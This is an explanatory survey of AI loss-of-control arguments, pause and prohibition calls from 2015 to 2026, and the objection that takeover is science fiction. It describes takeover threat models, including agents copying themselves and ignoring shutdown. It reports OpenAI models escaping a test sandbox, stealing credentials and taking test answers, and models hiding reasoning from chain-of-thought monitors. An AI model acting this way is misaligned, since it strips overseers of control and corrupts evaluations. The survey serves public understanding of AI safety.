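# Calls for a Pause on Advanced AI, and Why Warnings of AI Takeover Are Dismissed as Science Fiction

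## What loss of control means, and what a call for a pause is

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that matter to them. The worry is nearly as old as the electronic computer, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. Since 2015, and with growing force in 2025 and 2026, scientists, AI company staff, campaigners and members of the public have warned that advanced AI could cause this. Many of them have asked for a slowdown, a pause or a ban. Others, including some prominent AI researchers, dismiss the warnings, often because they sound like film plots. The two sides disagree partly because people use the same few words to mean different things.

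### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Developers train its behaviour rather than programming it line by line. They start with a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data through the network, and whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the connections so that later outputs improve. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers adapt the model for use, often through reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and adjusts the network to produce more of the kind that score well. The scores can come from human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic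 checks. Developers cannot fully predict or control the resulting behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

Unlike frontier models, narrow systems are competent at only one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing Go. Developers can turn a frontier model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a memory, a web browser, or a computer interface. An agent carries out a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. It can book a flight, for example, while a chatbot can only explain how to book one. When an agent gets something wrong, people have less time to step in before the error does harm.

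Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Training can fail to achieve this in at least two ways. First, developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment that the *Report* describes, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. Second, a model may generalize incorrectly from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. No one could have seen the fault during training, because collecting the coin and going to that spot earned the same reward.

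The *Report* calls alignment an open scientific problem. It is furthest from solved for superintelligence, which here means AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. (Since September 2026 the White House has used the word for AI of every kind.) In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the company still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence, and that it was unclear whether its current work would lead to one (reported in The Next Web, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

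Alignment and control are separate. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable. Good enough safeguards might also keep a misaligned system under control, so misalignment leads to loss of control only if the safeguards fail too.

### Loss of control, takeover and extinction

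Official definitions of loss of control differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). That might include a model that its operators could not steer for one afternoon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets a higher bar, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on a working definition for policymakers. It proposed grading cases by severity (how many people a case affects, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to stop). A case low on both is a deviation. A severe case is bounded loss of control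 if people can still end it and strict loss of control if they cannot.

AI takeover is the extreme form of loss of control, in which AI systems, not people, hold the decisive power over what happens. Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. A takeover could cause extinction, but people might also survive one and have no further say in their future. Three imagined cases show how the terms differ.

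One way to lose control is for a society to slowly hand its decisions to AI. Firms replace staff with AI because it is cheaper, ministries and banks follow, and there is no clear point at which people stop deciding. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies that gain from automation can use their growing wealth to sway both politics and public opinion. The *Report* calls this passive loss of control, as opposed to the active kind, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight. Passive loss of control can end in a takeover that no human or AI planned. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, objects that they assume uninterrupted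 technical progress, and that in one of them people hand over decisions without ever challenging the AI systems. The objection is fair, since people who lose their livelihoods can vote, strike and sue. Whether that resistance would outweigh the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe is an open question. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) nevertheless expects loss of control to emerge gradually.

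Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of its cloud computing accounts, with permission to rent machines and run code. Because of a fault in its training, the agent starts copies of itself on machines the company cannot trace, and the copies keep running after engineers send the shutdown command. This is a loss of control but not a takeover, because governments, armies and markets carry on as before. The damage might be a large bill or a broken power grid, depending on what the agent could reach.

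In a deliberate seizure of power, AI systems hide what they are doing, gain access to money, computers or weapons, disable the means of stopping them, and end up with decisive power. "Deliberate" here means that the systems follow a plan that serves a goal, whether or not they have feelings. A person could also cause such a seizure by designing or instructing a system to undermine control. Whether humans would then go extinct depends on the systems' goals and on whether living humans get in the way of them.

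In all three cases, AI systems end up with something that people have lost. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. That requires the freedom to choose and change goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and parts whose own goals fit those of the whole. People lose some control when any of these fails. One of their examples is a court that can no longer do its job because it is swamped with fake evidence that people have made with AI. No AI system has taken over the court or escaped anyone's control.

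On this view, control also depends on whose control we mean. When a delivery driver steals the cargo, the driver is in control but the delivery company is not. Similarly, a developer might keep control of its models while the public loses its say. The definition includes harms we would miss if we asked only whether we could switch the system off. It is also very broad, since it includes an airline chatbot that grants discounts against company policy. A sceptic about takeover can therefore agree with Chin and colleagues that loss of control is possible far below superintelligence, and has been for a long time.

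### The argument for worry

The case for taking active loss of control seriously comes down to five steps:

1. Developers build AI systems that can plan and act better than people at most things that matter.
2. Some of these systems have goals that differ from what people intended.
3. A system with such goals has reason to resist correction, because correction would keep it from reaching them.
4. It has enough skill, and enough access to the world, to resist successfully.
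5. People lose control, and if the systems then decide what happens, the result is a takeover.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell defended most of this chain against colleagues who rejected it in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). A common reply to the claim about differing goals is that a truly intelligent machine would work out the right goals for itself. Russell answers with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Making a self-driving car a better driver does not cause it to refuse some addresses. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert society to complete its task would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell agrees that it would understand but denies that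 this helps, because a harm that the goal leaves out does not count against the plan. Brooks's point has become somewhat stronger since then, as models trained on human writing learn a good deal about what people want. But a model can know what people want without acting on it, and training rewards only what the scoring measures.

The step about resisting correction rests on an idea called instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, continued operation and freedom from interference, so a system that pursues a goal competently will tend to acquire all three. Uuk and colleagues explain that researchers use "power-seeking" to mean this tendency, not political ambition. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, held that AI would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell replied that no one needs to build one in, because a machine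 that is switched off cannot finish its task.

That reply is sound for a system that pursues one goal steadily over a long time. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained models do this. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation, and for strategic deception, "weakly plausible". This rating, which grades the evidence and is not a probability, means that the results point toward the behaviour but come from tests too artificial to settle the matter.

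To succeed, a system would need to evade oversight, carry out long plans and block countermeasures. Whether present systems come close is disputed. Success would also depend partly on people's choices. The *Report* stresses that the environment in which people deploy a system is critical, including what it can access and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot has few of the opportunities that an agent with cloud access has. Russell thinks a plan to "just switch it off" would fail against a superintelligent machine because the machine would have anticipated it, much as nobody beats a champion Go program just by putting the stones on the right squares. The plan may work against a weaker system.

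The argument above doesn't require an AI to be conscious or malicious, just as a chess program can protect its king without feeling fear. The *Report* defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and it also defines the other relevant abilities by their outputs and effects, without assuming that the AI feels anything. The psychologist Steven Pinker has complained that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Some of them may, but this argument doesn't depend on AI having that psychology.

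The conclusion depends on every earlier step, so moderate doubts multiply. Someone who gives each of the first four steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets about a 41 percent chance that all four hold, while someone who gives each 50 percent gets about 6 percent. Modest differences on each step can therefore lead to very different conclusions, and expert opinion ranges from finding loss of control implausible to taking even extinction seriously. Rejecting the argument also does not rule out the slow handover, in which no system has to resist anything.

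### Five kinds of public statement

People who accept some or all of this argument have asked for quite different things.

| Kind of statement | Content | Would it slow development now? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A risk exists, or is of a certain size | No |
| Call for research | More work on making AI safe and controllable | No |
| Pacing | Build the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary | No |
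| Pause | Halt the training or release of the most capable models, for a fixed time or until a condition is met | Yes |
| Prohibition | Ban the building of superintelligence by law, usually until stated conditions are met | Only work toward superintelligence |

People can warn about AI without endorsing any particular policy. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement in 2023 acknowledging extinction risk, and a person could sign it and still believe that careful companies should press ahead. Someone who wants more research may expect it to keep up with the technology without any slowdown in development. A supporter of pacing doubts that, or at least wants a way to slow or stop development if needed, but may think that using it today would be premature, or useless while rivals continue.

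The difference between pacing and a pause is the easiest to miss. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) reported this request accurately. But ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, reported that the signatories had urged the government to slow the pace of development.

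Some signatories do want that. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment that the world must coordinate to slow down the race. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote more cautiously of the "possible need for coordination mechanisms". Both signed the same text, so a signature shows agreement with that text but not which of these views the signatory holds.

A prohibition on superintelligence differs from a general pause in what it covers as well as how long it lasts. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The ban has no end date, but it covers less than a halt to all frontier training would. When the institute, an advocacy group, announced the statement, it also praised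 what AI tools could do for human flourishing. A person can therefore favour prohibiting superintelligence but reject a general pause because it would hold back useful models. Someone else may want a six-month pause to let safety work catch up, but oppose a ban that lasts until scientists agree, because they may never do so.

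## The calls since 2015 and what each one asks for

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute circulated an open letter at its first conference, in Puerto Rico, and published it on 12 January. More than 150 people signed at first, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. They asked for research on how to make AI safe and beneficial. An accompanying twelve-page document sorted the research into four problems: verification (did we build the system right?), validity (did we build the right system?), security, and control (if we built it wrong, can we still fix it?). The signatories did not ask anyone to stop building AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the institute, was looking for common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people, such as the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thought the press exaggerated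 the danger. Later organisers also had to choose between making a strong demand and attracting a broad range of signatories.

### A six-month pause, and a single sentence

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the institute published a much stronger letter. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, Russell, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Their concerns included machine-made propaganda, the automation of jobs and loss of control. They wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to agree on shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly.

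No laboratory stopped. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". His complaint was fair, because the letter gave a minimum length for the pause but no test that a developer could pass in order to resume. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, wanted a stricter pause with no end date, because he thought solving alignment might take decades.

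Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, later gave a different reason for rejecting the letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody could have used the extra time well. He says the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good reason to doubt that six months would have done much for alignment research. It is a weaker reply to the letter's other requests, such as independent audits, regulation and public funding for safety research, because governments need years to set these up however capable the models are. Amodei also complains that legislation is slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published earlier in 2026.

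The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk on 30 May 2023. It calls for treating that risk as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The AI researcher David Krueger had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree on it than on a long letter. More than 100 professors of AI signed, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had signed the letter in March.

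A pause can also depend on test results instead of a fixed schedule. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that developers test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop related work too. They all resume once they have adequate precautions in place. Earlier calls for a moratorium had no such trigger. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93 percent agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. People could disagree widely about what counts as "sufficiently" dangerous, and the scheme fails if the tests miss the danger.

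### Prohibition, and what it would require

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would have goals that nobody chose and would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares want states to halt work toward superintelligence everywhere, with no end date. They would make it illegal to publish research that makes AI more powerful or efficient, or to run more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They also accept that states might have to destroy a data centre whose owners defied the ban.

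On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed the statement, as did the businessman Richard Branson, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The reasons ranged from people losing their economic role to extinction. The statement sets two conditions for lifting the ban, scientific consensus and public support, but doesn't specify who would judge when they have been met.

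A statement of that length also leaves open how a ban would work. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that banned training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitored those above 10²². Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, some twenty times the proposed limit. That limit is also far stricter than the one in the six-month letter.

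To enforce a limit on calculations, states would need to know where the chips are. The draft requires any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a declared and monitored facility. The number is so low because a secret project that stayed below it would make little progress. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and developers get perhaps 40 percent of that during training. At that rate, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the limit on calculations.

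If researchers learned to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, the same 16 chips would need only six months. The draft therefore also bans research that advances toward superintelligence or that makes the agreement harder to verify.

Under these terms, countries would have to let rivals check what their data centres were doing, and they would have to outlaw some scientific work. People could keep using existing models but would have to do without the benefits of stronger ones. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but they concede that new methods could weaken it and that the political will for it does not yet exist. The draft limits computation, which inspectors can measure, and so answers the common objection that no one can say exactly where superintelligence begins. However, these limits would also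 restrict a good deal of harmless work.

Campaigners meanwhile looked for allies outside the field. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, calls for humans to stay in charge of AI. More than 40 organisations endorsed it, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America, along with campaign groups such as Pause AI and ControlAI. Video creators have led a separate statement called Team Human.

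### Company staff ask for a brake

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' request for tools to slow automated AI research, appeared on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later counted 1,324. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised it, according to Notebookcheck. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies.

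The signatories' main reason was that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. AI systems that design their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, could improve faster than people learn to understand or control them. Every company and country is also under pressure not to slow down alone. A recent incident had made the worry more concrete. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment. They then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

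The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count that compares the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Senior people signed at a much higher rate, and the list included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatures are good evidence of what many research leaders think but little evidence of the views of the other 96 percent of staff, who may have disagreed, kept quiet or never seen the text.

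The mild wording helped attract these signatories, and Mowshowitz approves of that compromise. Their views differ widely. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be needed, while his colleague Micah Carroll wrote that the world might soon urgently want one, or even "an indefinite ban on AI development".

Soares thought the signatories had weakened their statement too much in order to agree on it. It opens by saying that a better future with AI "is not guaranteed", whereas experts, he says, disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent. He argues that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. The comparison is a good argument for candour, and it shows that someone can favour a halt without being sure of disaster. But a single authority can close a bridge, and drivers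 can take another road, while a halt to AI needs rival states to agree. The signatories were asking for the means to make such an agreement possible.

### September 2026

Within a week in September, four people inside the leading companies went further in public. The first, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on 6 September, three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described an "existential debate" inside OpenAI over how far and how fast to go.

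In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) bases his case on a problem with monitoring. OpenAI mainly monitors its models by reading their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The company tries not to reward or penalise anything in this text, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide things there. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down.

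Pachocki concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes companies will voluntarily slow down until there are shared safety standards that developers must meet before continuing. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. He thinks the best argument for speed is that defenders will need powerful AI to protect against other people's AI. That argument depends on defenders being able to trust their own models, and his account of monitoring gives reason to doubt that they can. Meanwhile, OpenAI is steering its research toward recursive self-improvement because it believes it can't stay at the frontier otherwise.

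On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pre-training, resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and had signed *Pacing the Frontier* six weeks earlier. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives". By The Next Web's account, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but did not call it fake. In that account, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and Coxon thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

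Forlini objected in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (2026) that Coxon had not told people what to do about the danger. That is fair, since his post was a warning and not a plan, though it did include a view on who should decide. In an interview that week, Coxon placed the danger in the future without withdrawing his warning, saying that people did not have to worry about AI wiping out the world yet (TMZ, *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears*, 2026). He also told CBS News that AI development "doesn't look that different" from *The Terminator*, a comparison that critics more often use to dismiss such warnings (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns*, 2026).

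Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. The figure deserves little weight, since it is one person's judgement about an event with no past cases to check it against, but it is more informative that someone in his position believes it. Hubinger and Coxon had signed the same statement in July and agreed about the danger, yet Hubinger stayed and Coxon left. Staying makes sense if a careful company at the frontier lowers the overall risk, as Anthropic has argued since its founding, but Coxon no longer accepted that argument.

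In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." In July, "pacing" had meant only preparing the means to slow down. Amodei did not want to halt training, but he wanted companies to take adequate time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had.

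Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group with greater capabilities could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The incident is good evidence that agents can go far beyond their instructions, but the timetable is his own forecast.

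His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and training. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
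3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian states, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman had told OpenAI's staff shortly before that the company was open to slowing down (Slashdot, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown*, 2026). By that evening the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei (Parekh, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei's second and third steps rely on governments, but the only step anyone had committed to was one that a company could take and define for itself.

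### How the demands changed

| Call | Who should act | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, January 2015 | Researchers and their funders | No restriction |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI laboratories, or governments if they refuse | At least six months, with no set test |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Not stated | No restriction |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | All states | No end date |
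| Prohibition statement, October 2025 | Governments | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government, with other states | No restriction yet |
| Pachocki, September 2026 | Companies first, then governments | Shared safety bars |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Companies, then democracies, then all states | Safety work keeps up with capabilities |

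Insiders had warned about AI from the start. DeepMind's founders signed the 2015 call and three company heads signed the one in May 2023, but insiders did not begin to ask for limits on their own work until 2026. Amodei's essays show the shift over one year. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) criticised people who had called for "extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". He also argued that if companies in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would carry on. In a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted, he wrote that AI was such a "glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very hard to restrain it at all.

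In *Policy on the AI Exponential* Amodei proposed mandatory testing modelled on aviation safety, with government power to block a dangerous release. He reserved stronger measures for systems that look more like nuclear materials than aeroplanes. He called for a slowdown in September, and in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great and he believes that safe AI is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Over the year he remained worried about authoritarian rivals, but became more alarmed about the danger and more confident that safety researchers could use the extra time.

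Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that progress may soon require a slowdown and that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. The companies themselves describe their position this way, which is why the calls appeal to governments. A government can bind all the companies in its country, and only governments can make agreements with China. In September 2026 legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence, and in October scientists called for an international body to oversee AI.

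Anyone can check whether a fixed limit of six months has passed, but the later, conditional limits depend on safety tests that work. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, doubts that such tests exist: "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters." If the tests are poor, a dangerous model can pass them. Under a prohibition, poor tests would keep the ban in place, because developers have to show that superintelligence is safe before anyone may build it. Safe and useful systems may then have to wait for a proof that nobody knows how to give. Pachocki's report that monitoring gets harder as models improve strengthens the case for putting the burden of proof on developers, but it doesn't make the United States and China more likely to agree.

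## The objection that AI takeover is science fiction

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump had lunch at the White House with leaders of the main AI companies, some of whom had called for a slowdown that month. Trump promised the same day to "never stifle the growth" of the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, 2026). After the meeting, Vice President J. D. Vance said that many Americans hear "AI" and think of Skynet, the computer network that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He said they imagine terminators seizing the nuclear weapons and robots killing people, and "that's just not gonna happen" (quoted in IANS, *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*, 2026).

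Vance took other dangers seriously. He said that developers might be careless about whether their products work and whether they hurt people, and that the most obvious harmful use of frontier models so far was helping hackers. He wanted to try competition, product liability and better cyber defence before any large new set of regulations. But in the remarks that IANS quotes, he compared a takeover to a film instead of giving a reason why it would not happen. Careless developers and models that are good at breaking into computers could also contribute to a loss of control, even without Terminator-style robots.

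People who call AI takeover science fiction may mean at least four things: that people believe in it because of films, that it resembles the plot of a story, that it requires a machine that becomes conscious and hates us, or that nobody has explained how it would happen. A person can hold one of these views without the others, and answering one may not answer the rest.

### A shared history

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial workers revolt and kill every human but one. Scientists took up the idea of machines taking control soon after computers existed. In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing said that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" at some stage, citing Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). He also gave reasons that did not come from Butler's plot. He thought that thinking machines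 would soon outstrip our "feeble powers" because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." He later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew.

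The best-known image of AI takeover comes from *The Terminator* (1984). In 2009, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked a panel of researchers to examine worries about losing control of computers. The panel was "skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors" (quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy 2021), and it doubted both an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control. The panel's view is good evidence of what leading researchers thought in 2009, but weaker evidence about today's systems, which developers build with methods that only a minority of researchers pursued then.

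### Fear that comes from films

One way to dismiss the warnings is to explain where they come from:

1. Films have shown people machines that take over.
2. People fear AI takeover because of those films and not because of evidence.
3. A fear with that origin tells us nothing about real machines, so we can disregard it.

In Asia Times, Jan Krikke, a former Japan correspondent, traces Western anxiety about AI to *The Terminator* and to *WarGames* (1983), in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war. He writes that people in Asia usually see the same technologies as tools. Scientific American's *Why Henry Kissinger--or Anyone Else--Shouldn't Fear AI* likewise blames *The Terminator* and similar films for part of the public's fear of self-driving cars. But it also blames companies that put the cars on the road before demonstrating their benefits, and mentions a recent fatal crash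 in Arizona.

Experiments and interviews with audiences can help show how much films contribute to the fear. Krikke's contrast between continents is weaker evidence than it seems, because if villainous robots can make one culture too fearful, friendly ones can make another too calm. But we can still work out what would follow if the second premise were entirely true and films explained all of the fear.

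Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 new technologies are catastrophic, so with no other information each has a 5 percent chance of being so. Suppose also that people warn about 60 percent of the catastrophic ones and 20 percent of the harmless ones, which makes a warning three times as likely when the danger is real. They will then warn about 30 catastrophic technologies and 190 harmless ones, so a technology that people warn about has a 30 in 220 chance of being catastrophic, or about 14 percent. The warning triples the odds of catastrophe, from 1:19 to 3:19.

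Now suppose that people have seen so many films that they also raise the alarm about 60 percent of the harmless technologies. They warn about 30 dangerous technologies and 570 harmless ones, so the estimate returns to where it started, at 30 in 600, or 5 percent. Someone who proves that films caused a warning has shown that the warning is not evidence of danger, but not that the technology is safe. To get below 5 percent, a critic would need a reason to think that warnings are more common for harmless technologies than for dangerous ones. If films explain only part of the fear, and raise the rate of false alarms from 20 to 40 percent, the estimate is about 7 percent.

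The same arithmetic calls for caution when counting signatures. A thousand signatories who read the same essays and saw the same films have not given a thousand independent warnings, so nobody should multiply the odds by three for each signatory.

The calculation also treats a warning as if it came with no reasons. Once someone gives reasons, we can check those directly, and their origin matters much less. The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs in 1932 and conceived of the nuclear chain reaction the following year. Other physicists could test his idea without knowing what he had been reading. Likewise, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki reports that monitoring is becoming less reliable, and whether that is true does not depend on what films he has seen. Vance may be right about "a lot of Americans", but his remark does not address Pachocki's claim.

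### A warning that looks like a plot

A critic may object to the content of the belief rather than its causes. Screenwriters choose events because they are exciting, not because they are likely, and a superhuman machine that turns on its makers is the kind of event they would choose. So perhaps the scenario has spread because it is exciting, and we should consider it less likely for that reason.

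In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported on two groups of professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability of a break in relations between the superpowers, and the other estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, even though every case of an invasion followed by a break is also a case of a break. The invasion made the story more believable by supplying a cause. A vivid account of AI takeover may mislead listeners in the same way.

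However, a resemblance to fiction is, on its own, a poor guide to what will happen. Novelists have written about time machines, but they also wrote about moon landings and atomic bombs before there were any. The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a better argument in *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, because he compares particular storytelling habits with how AI works in practice.

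The first habit is to make inventions sudden, skipping the months or years of dull work it takes to get something working. Lee thinks people who expect AI to become superintelligent within hours or days also leave out this work, since the most advanced training systems are very complex and each new version takes a long time to produce. Stories also tend to have one villain, but AI companies run a separate copy of a model for each customer. If one copy tried to seize power, people could use many others of similar intelligence to stop it. And in stories, AIs are characters with desires of their own. Lee replies that present systems do not set their own goals, and that nobody has reason to build ones that do, because an AI is more useful under close control. Some people answer that we would have to let a superhuman AI act freely because we could not follow its ideas. Lee considers this another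 film cliché, the misunderstood genius, since real geniuses can usually explain their ideas.

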